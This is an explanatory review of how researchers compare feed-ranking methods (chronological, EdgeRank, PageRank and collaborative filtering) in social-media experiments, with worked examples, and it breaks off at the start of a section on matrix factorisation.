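# Recommendation algorithms as experimental variables in social-media research: time-based ranking, EdgeRank, PageRank and collaborative filtering compared

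## What it means to vary a feed-ranking method

A feed is the ordered list of posts that a social-media platform shows a user, and the ranking method is the rule that orders them. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X build a separate feed for each person. Twitter, now X, originally showed the newest posts first. Most large platforms now order posts by a machine-learned prediction of what the user will like, reply to, share or watch. Scholars and commentators worry that this kind of ranking spreads false claims, rewards hostility and divides voters.

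Researchers can test the effects of a feed-ranking method by changing it, leaving the rest of the platform alone and measuring what else changes. Four methods come up most often: time-based ranking, which sorts posts newest first; EdgeRank, Facebook's early formula; PageRank, which rates an account by the accounts that link to it; and collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked. Comparing them is complicated because changes to a working platform rarely affect only the order of posts, and because users on one method affect users on another.

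### From candidate pool to feed

A platform cannot score every post each time someone opens the app, so it first gathers a candidate pool of posts that could appear in that user's feed. Engineers call this pool the "inventory" (Edelson, 2025, *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*). Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the usual pool at a few hundred posts. The ranking method scores each post in the pool, and the platform sorts the posts by score. Time-based ranking works the same way, with the posting time as the score.

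X (2026) has published the steps that produce its "For You" feed. The system draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a similarity search of posts by other accounts across the platform. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked authors. A model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each remaining post, among other actions, and the post's score is a weighted sum of those predictions. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly. The highest-scoring posts make up the feed.

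Changing the pool of posts and changing their order are different treatments. Suppose a user follows three accounts, which have posted A, B and C. No reordering of these posts can show the user post D from a stranger, which has to be added to the pool. Order still matters because people stop scrolling. In 2016, before Instagram introduced ranking, its users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds. If the user in the example reads two posts and leaves, the order determines which of the three goes unread. Researchers call a post's appearance in a user's feed an exposure, and they usually have to count exposures near the top, where people look.

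The most familiar comparison, between an "algorithmic" and a chronological feed, often changes both the pool of posts and how they are sorted. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between the two feeds. The algorithmic feed added posts from accounts the user did not follow, and it also reordered and hid posts from accounts the user did follow. Any difference between the two groups therefore reflects the combined effect of these changes, and the comparison cannot show how much of it came from the sorting.

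*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds. For some participants, the extension moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity further down, which changed the order of the feed. For others, the researchers wanted more such posts near the top but had no access to X's full inventory, so they inserted posts from other participants' feeds, which changed the pool of posts. The first intervention cut exposure to these posts by 91 per cent relative to its control group, and the second raised it by 23 per cent. To isolate the effect of the ranking method, a study has to give every method the same candidate pool.

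### Treatment, control and random assignment

A researcher might assign half of a group of X users to a chronological feed for seven weeks and the other half to the algorithmic feed. The treatment is the condition the researcher introduces, and the control is the condition it is compared with. The outcome is whatever the researcher measures in both groups, such as hours of use or opinions about a war.

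Which feed counts as the treatment depends on which one participants were already using. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76 per cent of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, so for them the chronological feed was the change. For the other 24 per cent, the algorithmic feed was the change. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. The effects of switching it on and switching it off therefore need to be measured separately.

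Random assignment means that chance, not the user's choice, determines who gets which feed. Participants who had already chosen the chronological feed were more likely than the rest to have a college education (63 against 56 per cent) and to use X for hard news (73 against 68 per cent). If the researchers had compared people on the feeds they had chosen, a difference in political opinion might have come from education or news habits. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in traits that nobody recorded.

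Both groups see a ranked feed. As Narayanan points out, newest-first is an algorithm too, and a chronological feed can also favour people who already have a large audience. It is a convenient control because it is simple and familiar, but it does not show what social media would look like without design choices.

### What people see, do and feel

Outcomes fall on three levels: what appears in people's feeds, what they do on the platform, and what they believe or feel. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that measured all three. The researchers studied 23,377 adult Facebook users in the United States, combining records of each person's feed content and activity with several rounds of surveys on political attitudes.

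A ranking change that alters what users see may not alter their engagement or their attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and they spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes showed no detectable change. On X, Piccardi and colleagues found that users' feelings changed along with their exposure, while time spent and rates of liking and reposting did not differ significantly between the groups, though a larger study might detect small differences. Engagement data are therefore a poor measure of attitudes, and a record of what people saw does not show that it persuaded them.

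The feeling these studies measure most often is affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own political side and how they feel about the other. It differs from disagreement about policy, since two people can hold nearly the same views on tax and still despise each other's parties.

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 20 has a gap of 60 degrees. Gauthier and colleagues calculated affective polarization from ratings of both US parties, whereas Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the opposing side, so degrees in the two studies do not measure quite the same thing.

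In the browser-extension experiment, pushing hostile posts down the feed warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-point thermometer, and inserting such posts cooled them by 2.48. Both changes are small, though Piccardi and colleagues note that each equals roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling at its recent pace. The experiment doesn't show how long the effects last, because participants answered the final survey the day after it ended. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* uses the thermometer along with two other measures, one based on the traits people ascribe to opponents and the other on how well people understand them.

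### Feedback and spillover

Users and ranking methods shape each other in a feedback loop. The feed determines which posts a person sees. The person likes some, skips others and perhaps follows a new account. The platform records these actions as evidence of taste and uses them to build the next feed.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that was trying to discourage late-night use. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to get some sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the platform removed the boost. The researchers suggest that the recommender had previously shown some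 users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. Their responses to the campaign videos revealed this preference, which then shaped later recommendations. A ranking change can therefore keep affecting users after it is removed, so a study that tests two methods in sequence on the same group may be measuring lingering effects of the first while testing the second.

The loop does not need a learning model. In the X experiment, people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activist accounts, which changed their candidate pools. When Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds available to each group, conservative accounts made up a share of posts 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched than for people who had stayed chronological throughout. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arcamona,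 Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, describe how ranking also influences what people produce, because creators adopt practices that make their work more visible.

Because the loop runs through other people, one user's feed affects other users. A comparison of individuals can miss this spillover. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. A user on a chronological feed still sees what friends reshare, and the friends may have found those posts through the algorithm. Each condition therefore affects the other, which shrinks the measured difference between them.

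Competition can also cause spillover, because a creator who gains viewers under one ranking method may take them from someone else. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that Facebook found both competition and direct network effects interfering with its content-ranking experiments. Spillover can also occur through training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines experiments in which two recommendation algorithms learn from shared data. Each algorithm learns partly from behaviour that the other produced, so the experiment gives a biased estimate of what would happen if the company moved every user from one to the other.

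Debates about public discourse are usually about that last quantity, the effect of switching everyone, which can be far larger than the effect on individuals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 additional votes among the people who received it and another 280,000 through their friends, so a study of recipients alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

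Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect spillover to push most estimates towards zero, and they interpret the field's many null results accordingly. Their reasoning is sound for resharing but weaker for competition, where one group's gain can be the other's loss and the comparison can exaggerate the difference. Neither bias is easy to correct afterwards, but researchers can address both in the study design by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same feed. Platforms have done this in their own product tests for years, while the academic collaborations with Meta assigned individuals. However, a study with a few hundred clusters has much less statistical precision than one with many thousands of individuals, and friendships seldom divide neatly into clusters.

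### Why researchers use simple rules

Facebook replaced EdgeRank with machine learning long ago, and X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from its For You system. Experiments that rank feeds with one-line formulas therefore use much simpler methods than these platforms do now.

A learned model is difficult to vary because it has no separate part for recency, or for closeness to the author, that a researcher could switch off while leaving the others in place. Outsiders also cannot keep the model constant. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that platforms frequently change the weights in their ranking formulas, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can alter its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing. Publishing the code helps only partly, because the trained model that X packaged with its May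 2026 code is a miniature, and Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reported that X had released For You code again by August.

A researcher can state a simple ranking rule in full, apply it to the same candidate pool as the other rules, and change nothing else. When two feeds produce different results, the researcher then knows what differed between them. Another team can run the identical rule years later. However, simple rules are less realistic. Findings about EdgeRank concern the principles in its formula, such as favouring people the user is close to, and do not automatically apply to the feed that Facebook runs today.

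Researchers have tested ranking methods in several settings, which range from the most controlled to the most realistic. In simulations with rule-following agents, researchers run an entire artificial population under one method and then under another. This avoids spillover between conditions, but the results depend on the behaviour the modeller assumes. In simulations with language-model agents, a large language model replaces those fixed rules and generates the simulated users' posts and choices. In mock-platform studies, human participants use a site built to look like social media. Audits and user surveys record what deployed feeds show people, and what people think of it, without changing the ranking. Randomised experiments on live platforms change the feeds of real users.

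## How time-based ranking and EdgeRank order posts

Time-based ranking uses only the time each post went up. EdgeRank, which Facebook used around 2010, also favours recent posts, but it combines recency with how close the viewer is to the people involved and what those people did. Each rule can be written in one line, but both leave researchers with decisions that can change a study's results.

### What "newest first" leaves open

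Under time-based ranking, each new post enters at the top of the feed and pushes the others down one place. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) models this as "last in, first out" and notes that newer messages displace older ones regardless of quality.

Ranking posts by time leaves open whose posts are ranked, so feeds that draw on different accounts can all be called "chronological". Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, compared two newest-first feeds in a simulation with 1,000 users and 12 posts per feed. One feed drew on posts by everyone. The other gave up to 60 per cent of its places to followed accounts and filled the rest from the whole site. The first feed showed 38.5 per cent of posts to at least one user, and the second showed 93.1 per cent.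 A site-wide feed shows everyone the same few newest posts, so a post can drop out within the hour. A post stays among the newest for much longer when it is ranked only against posts from the handful of accounts a user follows.

Researchers must also decide whether to include reposts. Neither Facebook nor Twitter originally let users repost, but according to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people who speak of a chronological feed usually mean one that includes reposts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of Twitter, found that participants' chronological feeds included posts from accounts they did not follow, because accounts they did follow had reposted them. A researcher who includes reposts must also decide whether a repost keeps the original post's time or gets a new one, which would send an old post back to the top.

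Researchers also have to choose how long a post stays eligible for the feed. Morini and colleagues used 36 hours. A cut-off like this makes little difference to someone who follows hundreds of busy accounts and never scrolls back that far, but it can leave someone who follows five quiet accounts with an empty feed.

Researchers who rely on a platform's own chronological feed also accept the platform's choices about which posts to include, sometimes without knowing it. *Want to be on the top?* (Bucher, 2012) describes how Facebook changed its "Most Recent" feed in February 2011. Most users believed the feed showed every update from every friend, but Facebook changed the default to friends and pages "you interact with most". It did not notify users, and it put the setting that reversed the change at the bottom of a drop-down menu.

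### How frequent posters crowd out the rest

In a newest-first feed, an account's expected share of the places equals its share of the posts. Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues derive this in *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (2018) by treating the feed as a queue with a fixed number of places. If an account produces a fraction *s* of the posts that reach a user, and the user reads the top *K* places, the account fills *sK* of them on average. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K*.

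Suppose a user follows eleven accounts and reads ten posts. Ten of the accounts each post once a day, and the table shows what happens as the eleventh posts more often.

| Posts per day by the eleventh account | Its average places out of ten | Chance that a given once-a-day account appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 29% |
| 40 | 8.0 | 18% |

At 20 posts a day, the busy account makes up two-thirds of the posts the user reads, and each of the other accounts has less than a one-in-three chance of appearing. When the busy account doubles its output, the others' chances fall further, even though their own posting hasn't changed.

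The calculation assumes that posts arrive at random times and that the user looks once. If the busy account posts 20 times in a day and all the accounts together produce 30 posts, a user who reads ten posts at each of three evenly spaced visits could see almost all of them. The crowding therefore depends on the user's reading habits as well as on the ranking rule. Participants in *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), an interview study of a social network with chronological feeds, valued time order most when they checked their feeds often.

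### The dispute over neutrality

This crowding is the main argument against treating a chronological feed as a neutral baseline. Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology warn that showing every post as it happens lets the noisiest users drown out others. Facebook (2021) defends its own ranking on similar grounds, saying that without it, acquaintances who post frequently can bury posts from the people a user is closest to. Facebook has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but accounts that post more often do take up a larger share of a chronological feed.

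A biased baseline can distort a study's results. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) measured how much Twitter's algorithm amplified each account by counting its posts in participants' engagement-based timelines and subtracting its posts in their chronological ones. By this measure, the algorithm reduced news outlets the most, and the paper suggests that this is because they post more often than ordinary accounts. The subtraction cannot show whether Twitter was suppressing news or the chronological timeline had an excess of it.

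Time-based ranking is a useful baseline even though it is not neutral. It does not predict what a user will do, so comparing it with a predictive feed that draws on the same candidate posts shows what prediction adds. Its bias is also easy to calculate in advance, unlike that of a learned model. Hargreaves and colleagues used a newest-first model as a baseline for judging how far Facebook's feed departed from the supply of posts before the 2018 Italian election. Time-based ranking also matters in practice. As Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) point out in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, EU law requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, and a chronological feed is an obvious candidate.

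Some simulations use random order as the baseline instead, but a random draw from the same pool also gives each account a share of the feed equal to its share of the posts. Giving every account the same space would remove the advantage of frequent posting, but Hargreaves and colleagues note that it penalises prolific publishers. Technical arguments can't settle whether a baseline should treat posts equally or authors equally.

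Time-based ranking is a good control for studying how prediction changes a feed, but a poor standard for how much attention an account should get. Researchers can limit confusion between these two uses by reporting exposure per post as well as per account, since an outlet that loses places only because it posts a lot will have very different results on the two measures.

### EdgeRank's origin and formula

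Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, and employees at first adjusted the ranking by hand. MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* quotes Chris Cox, a Facebook vice-president, who called this "turning knobs" to move photos up a little and stories from apps down a little. Businesses and clubs began creating Facebook Pages in late 2007, so more posts competed for space in each feed, and the company moved to ranking posts with a formula.

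Two Facebook engineers explained EdgeRank at the company's 2010 f8 developer conference. *EdgeRank, the Facebook Newsfeed Algorithm* (2010), a blog post from that August, passes on a summary by MIT researcher Michael Bernstein. The Next Web's *Everything you need to know about Facebook's EdgeRank* (2011) and Bucher's article describe the same formula.

Facebook called each item that could appear in a feed, such as a photo or a status update, an object. An edge is an interaction with an object, such as a like, a comment or a tag. Publishing the object creates the first edge, so even a post that nobody has reacted to has a score. For a given viewer, the score is

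**score = sum over all edges of (affinity × weight × time decay)**

Affinity stands for how close the viewer is to the person behind the edge, weight for how much that type of interaction counts, and time decay for how recent it is. Suppose Ana opens Facebook, and one of the candidates is a photo that her friend Maya posted this morning. Tom has commented on it, and Lee, with whom Ana has never interacted, has liked it. With invented values, the score works out as follows:

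| Edge | Affinity | Weight | Time decay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya posts the photo | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Tom comments | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Lee likes it | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.30** |

EdgeRank multiplies the factors for each edge, so an edge with a zero in any factor adds nothing to a post's score. This is why Lee's like doesn't raise the post in Ana's feed. EdgeRank then adds the edges together, so a lively discussion among Ana's friends can raise a post by someone she barely knows.

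### What each factor does

**Affinity.** Facebook estimated affinity from users' behaviour. Bucher lists private messages and frequent visits to a friend's profile among the actions that raised it. Engineers wrote the affinity formula by hand, without machine learning. Affinity also ran in one direction, a finding The Next Web attributes to a one-month experiment that Weber (2010, *Facebook News Feed Settings*) ran for the Daily Beast. If Ana keeps clicking on Maya's photos, she sees more of Maya's posts, but Maya does not see more of hers. Widening the gap between high and low affinities concentrates a feed on a few close contacts. Setting all affinities equal leaves only weight and time to determine the ranking.

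Accounts of EdgeRank differ on which relationship affinity measures. In Bernstein's summary, it is the viewer's closeness to each person who has interacted with the post, as in the table. Bucher defines it as the relationship between the viewer and the post's creator. If Maya's 0.8 applies to all three edges, the photo's score rises from 1.30 to 2.56, and Lee's like now counts. Under Bernstein's version, the first people to comment help determine who sees the post next. For example, if the author's school friends comment first, the post scores well with other school friends.

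**Weight.** Bucher and The Next Web both say comments weigh more than likes because they take more effort. The Next Web also guesses that photos and videos weigh the most, followed by links and then status updates. Narayanan's essay describes the weight purely as a content weight, which engineers set according to what they expected people to engage with. Only the ratios matter, since doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged. Raising the weight of comments relative to likes moves up posts that start long exchanges, including hostile ones. In 2011, The Next Web told marketers that political posts could produce endless back-and-forth, but warned that they could also polarise.

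**Time decay.** Fast decay favours whatever happened most recently, while slow decay keeps popular older posts near the top. Bucher applies decay to the age of each edge, so a new comment can revive a post from last week. The version in Narayanan's essay instead divides by the age of the post, so a late comment does not reset the decay. With very fast decay, Bucher's version approaches a feed sorted by latest interaction, and only a version based on the post's age approaches a chronological feed.

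### The affinity loop

Every interaction with a friend raises affinity, so that friend's next post ranks higher and the viewer gets another chance to interact. Suppose Ana feels equally close to two friends but happens to comment on one friend's post on Monday. On Tuesday that friend's posts rank higher, so Ana is more likely to see them and respond again. The other friend's posts drop down the feed, where she is less likely to see them. After a few weeks, the scores may show a strong preference for the first friend, even though the difference began with a chance comment.

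Bucher calls this a "circular logic", because users cannot like or comment on a post unless they can see it. This most disadvantages people with no history. Weber's experiment included a new member, Phil, who posted several times a day during his first week but did not reach most of his friends' feeds. *How Facebook decides what to show you*, a blog post about the experiment, quotes Weber's label for the problem, "Facebook's Bias Against Newcomers". Under time-based ranking, Phil's frequent posting would have helped him.

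### Why Facebook replaced it

Facebook moved News Feed ranking to machine learning in about early 2011. Lars Backstrom, then the engineering manager for News Feed ranking, told MarTech in 2013 that the new model had as many as 100,000 weights. By then, the company had not used the word "EdgeRank" internally for about two and a half years. Some outside accounts still described EdgeRank as the current method after the change, including Bucher's article, which covers the News Feed as of August 2011.

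The main reason was scale. By 2013 more than a billion people used Facebook each month, 18 million Pages competed for their attention, and a typical user had about 1,500 stories that could appear on each visit. One set of hand-chosen weights also cannot suit everyone. A formula that ranks photos above links does so even for a user who ignores photos, whereas a learned model can learn each user's habits, including which types of post they respond to from each friend. Affinity, weight and decay remained inputs to the new system, but Backstrom said that other factors had become "equally important".

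### What a study of EdgeRank has to choose

Facebook never published the values it used in EdgeRank, so researchers who use it in a study are testing their own version of the formula. They have to choose the weights, decide whose affinity counts, and set its starting value. Participants who join a new mock platform have no history with one another. If their affinities start at zero, every post scores zero. If they all start at the same value, the feed depends only on weight and time until people begin to interact, and a short study may end before affinity has much effect. Researchers can avoid this by importing existing friendships or running a warm-up period before they measure anything.

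Depending on the shape of the decay curve, the order of posts can change even when nobody interacts with them. For example, suppose two posts have had no interactions beyond their publication. One is ten hours old, and its affinity multiplied by its weight is 3. The other is two hours old, and the same product is 1. Dividing by age gives scores of 0.30 and 0.50, so the newer post ranks higher. Four hours later, the scores are 0.21 and 0.17, and the older post ranks higher. Under exponential decay, both scores shrink by the same proportion every hour, so the order stays the same until someone interacts with one of the posts.

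Researchers have to choose how quickly a post's score falls with age. *BiRank* (2017), a method for predicting which items will become popular from who comments on them, uses exponential decay with constants that must be tuned to each site. One feed simulated by Morini and colleagues adds several signals instead of multiplying them, and its exponential recency term halves about every seven hours. They did not calibrate the feed's weights against real behaviour, and they warn against generalising from it to other settings.

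A poor choice of EdgeRank settings can erase the difference that a study is meant to measure. *An Agent-Based Model of Message Propagation in the Facebook Electronic Social Network* (2016) used its own version of EdgeRank and acknowledges that this version emphasised recency too much, giving the newest posts the best chance of being seen. A comparison between that version and a chronological feed might find little difference only because of the decay setting. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison with slower decay and different weights.

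## How PageRank and collaborative filtering order posts

EdgeRank estimates how close a viewer is to other people from the viewer's own interactions. PageRank relies much more on whom other people follow, and collaborative filtering on what they like. Neither method was designed for social-media feeds, so researchers have to adapt both before comparing them with simpler rules like time-based ranking and EdgeRank.

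### The random surfer

*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes Google as a Stanford prototype that indexed at least 24 million web pages. PageRank measures a page's importance by the links that point to it. A link counts for more if it comes from an important page, and a page that links to many others divides its influence among them. On a social network, accounts take the place of pages, and follows the place of links.

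Brin and Page explain PageRank with an imaginary "random surfer". On a social network, the surfer would start at a random account and repeatedly move to one of the accounts that the current account follows. Now and then the surfer gets bored and jumps to a random account anywhere on the network. An account's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there.

The damping factor, *d*, is the probability that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of a jump at each step. (Their prose describes *d* as the chance of getting bored, but in their equation that chance is 1 − *d*.) In a network of *N* accounts, the score is

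**PageRank = (1 − d)/N + d × sum over all followers of (follower's PageRank ÷ number of accounts that follower follows)**

*WTF* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013), a paper by Twitter engineers, uses this form. Brin and Page leave out the division by *N*, which makes every score *N* times larger but does not change the order.

Each account's score depends on its followers' scores, which depend on their own followers' scores. The computer therefore starts every account with the same score and applies the equation repeatedly until the scores stop changing. Suppose account 1 follows account 2, account 2 follows account 3, and account 3 follows account 2.

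| Round | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.617 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.376 | 0.574 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.581 | 0.369 |
| Final | 0.050 | 0.486 | 0.464 |

The scores of accounts 2 and 3 swing by smaller amounts each round and come within about 0.001 of their final values after about 30 rounds. Larger networks don't necessarily take many more rounds. Gupta and colleagues say dozens are typical, and Brin and Page could score 26 million web pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

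Accounts 2 and 3 have nearly equal scores, although account 2 has two followers and account 3 has only one. Account 2's extra follower, account 1, adds only 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04, because nobody follows account 1. Account 3's only follower is account 2, which has the highest score in the network and follows nobody else, so account 3 receives 85 per cent of account 2's score. If account 2 also followed account 1, account 3's score would drop from 0.464 to 0.257 without account 3 losing a follower.

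Researchers can also vary the damping factor. At zero, the follow graph has no influence and all three accounts score the same. At one, accounts 2 and 3 in this example would keep swapping scores and the calculation would never settle.

### From an account's score to a post's score

PageRank scores accounts, but a feed needs scores for posts. The simplest solution is to give each post its author's score. In the example, every post by account 2 would then rank above every post by account 3, regardless of age. Posts by the same author would tie, so the researcher would need a second rule to order them. An author with the top score who posted 50 times would fill the first 50 places. Any two users with the same candidate pool would also see the same feed.

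Multiplying the author's score by a time decay prevents old posts from staying at the top. Suppose a post loses half its score every seven hours. A post by account 3 then outranks one by account 2 if it is at least half an hour newer, while a post by account 1 has to be 23 hours newer. If the score halves every hour instead, the post by account 1 has to be only a little over three hours newer, and the feed starts to resemble a chronological one. As with EdgeRank, the choice of decay can hide the effect the study is meant to test.

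Some methods use a second graph to pass trust from authors to posts. In *RAProp*, Ravikumar, Talamadupula and colleagues (2013) first scored each tweet by the trustworthiness of its source, using features of the user, the tweet and any web page it referred to. They then linked tweets that agreed with one another and spread the scores along those links, so independent corroboration raised a tweet's score. On a collection of 16 million tweets, the precision of the top 30 search results was 53 per cent higher than with the best existing method. This result does not establish that the method would produce a good feed, because it comes from search, where a user wants accurate results on one subject.

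Another option is to include posts in the graph from the start. X's published code from before 2026 contains a component that keeps a graph of which users interacted with which posts and follows its links to find candidate posts. This approach scores or retrieves posts directly but, unlike ordinary PageRank, requires engagement data.

### Personalised PageRank and Who to Follow

Ordinary PageRank gives each account one score for the whole network, while personalised PageRank scores it separately for every viewer. The two differ only in where the random surfer jumps after getting bored. In Goel's lecture slides on Twitter's recommendations, the surfer starts at one user and always jumps back to that user. Accounts a few steps away in the follow graph therefore score higher than equally popular accounts far away. Brin and Page had suggested this variation in 1998.

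For account 3 in the earlier example, the personalised scores are 0 for account 1, 0.459 for account 2 and 0.541 for account 3 itself. Account 1 scores 0 because no chain of follows leads to it from account 3. Brin and Page thought personalisation could make the ranking "nearly impossible" to manipulate. This example helps explain why, since even a thousand fake accounts add nothing to a viewer's scores if the surfer can't reach them. For the same reason, real newcomers whom nobody follows yet also score 0.

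Twitter used personalised PageRank in Who to Follow, the feature it launched in 2010 to suggest accounts. As Gupta and colleagues describe, the system ran a random walk from each user and kept about 500 of the most visited accounts, which the engineers called the user's "circle of trust". It then listed every account they followed and scored both groups with a related method called SALSA. SALSA takes two steps at a time, from a member of the circle to an account that member follows, then back to a member who follows the same account. Accounts that many members followed scored high, and Twitter suggested those with the highest scores. The version in regular use blended the results of about 20 algorithms, so even this application did not test PageRank alone.

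Twitter's search and discovery features gave extra weight to content from people in the user's circle of trust, so the scores given to authors also affected the scores of their posts.

A researcher can study the network-wide effects of such a system by counting how often it suggests each account. *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2021) does this for Who to Follow and compares the counts with ordinary PageRank scores. The two measure different things, since an account can have a high PageRank and still rarely be suggested, for instance because most of the people near it already follow it.

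Suggestions also change the graph used in later calculations. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found follower counts rose across Twitter when it introduced Who to Follow, with the largest gains for accounts that were already popular. A researcher who runs PageRank on a Twitter follow graph is therefore partly measuring the effects of Twitter's recommendations. Twitter later replaced the original system with one based on machine learning, according to a University of Maryland notice for a talk on its history.

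### Tweepcred, Twitter's reputation score

Twitter also computed a general reputation score for each account. Co-founder Ev Williams mentioned a hidden score of this kind in an interview reported by Search Engine Land, and agreed with the interviewer that people would game it if Twitter made it public. The code the company has published since 2023 includes a score called Tweepcred.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the code calculates it. Tweepcred runs PageRank over the follow graph and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100:

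**Tweepcred = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank), rounded and kept between 0 and 100**

According to a comment in the code, this places the highest PageRank at about 95 and the lowest at about 15. Because the scale is logarithmic, multiplying an account's PageRank by ten adds only 12 points, and the 80-point range represents a ratio of nearly five million to one. A feed that multiplied post scores by Tweepcred would therefore favour famous accounts far less than one that used raw PageRank, although both would put the accounts in much the same order.

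Tweepcred also departs from the standard calculation by giving accounts flagged as verified the maximum starting weight and penalising accounts that follow far more people than they have followers. Researchers reproducing "Twitter's PageRank" have to decide whether to copy these adjustments, which reflect the company's judgement about who deserves a good reputation.

Bekavac and Mayer found that the Tweepcred score reached the 2025 timeline only as one input to the ranking model, and the published code does not show how much the model used it. Other parts of the code used the score more directly, including a search filter that could set a minimum score. X has since dropped hand-engineered features, so Tweepcred probably has no role in the current feed. A PageRank feed is best understood as a test of the idea that attention should go to accounts that well-followed accounts follow.

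### Learning from other people's likes

Collaborative filtering began as a way to cope with too much electronic text. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) described Tapestry, an experimental system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center for managing a stream of incoming documents. Readers recorded their reactions to documents, and colleagues could use those reactions to filter their own, which suited a small office where people knew whose judgement they trusted.

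*GroupLens* (1994) automated that choice for Netnews, a collection of internet discussion groups, so readers no longer had to know one another. It used other readers' ratings to predict how much someone would like an article, assuming that people who had agreed before would probably agree again.

Collaborative filtering does not need information about an item's content either, so it can recommend a photograph as long as some people have liked it. Shardanand and Maes (1995) point out that a system that filters by content needs machine-readable text or people to label each item by hand, which was a serious problem for music, photographs and video.

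*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), a paper on software for simulating recommender systems, distinguishes three common versions of collaborative filtering. User-based filtering finds similar users, item-based filtering finds similar items, and matrix factorisation describes users and items with a small set of learned numbers. All three can start from the same table of likes. In this example, Ana needs a recommendation, Eva has just joined, and the dog photo is a new post.

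| | Bus strike | School budget | Recipe | Football match | Dog photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | like | like | | | |
| Ben | like | like | like | | |
| Cara | like | | | like | |
| Dev | | | | like | |
| Eva | | | | | |

**User-based filtering** first measures how similar Ana is to each other user. A common measure is cosine similarity, which here is the number of posts both people liked divided by the square root of the product of their total likes. Ana liked two posts and Ben liked three, including both of Ana's, so their similarity is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. Cara also liked two posts, one of which Ana liked, so their similarity is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.50. Ana and Dev have no likes in common, so their similarity is zero.

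The system then scores each post that Ana hasn't liked by adding up her similarity to each person who liked it. The recipe gets 0.82 from Ben. The football match gets 0.50 from Cara and nothing from Dev, because Ana's similarity to him is zero. The system therefore recommends the recipe, whereas popularity ranking would have put the match above it for every user, because the match has twice as many likes.

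**Item-based filtering** applies the same formula to the columns, so two posts are similar if the same people liked them. The recipe's similarity is 0.58 to the bus strike and 0.71 to the school budget, both of which Ana liked, for a total of 1.28. The match scores 0.41 and 0, a total of 0.41, so Ana gets the recipe again.

Small changes to the rule can alter the result. Morini and colleagues also built a user-based feed that ranked posts by the number of similar users who had liked them, with newer posts first in a tie. If Ben and Cara both count as similar to Ana, the recipe and the match now have one like each, and Ana sees the newer post first. This ranking ignores the fact that Ben is much more similar to Ana than Cara is.

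### Matrix factorisation

User-based and item-based filtering compare rows or columns directly. Matrix factorisation instead gives each user and each post a short list of numbers, called factors, and predicts the user's interest by multiplying the two lists together:

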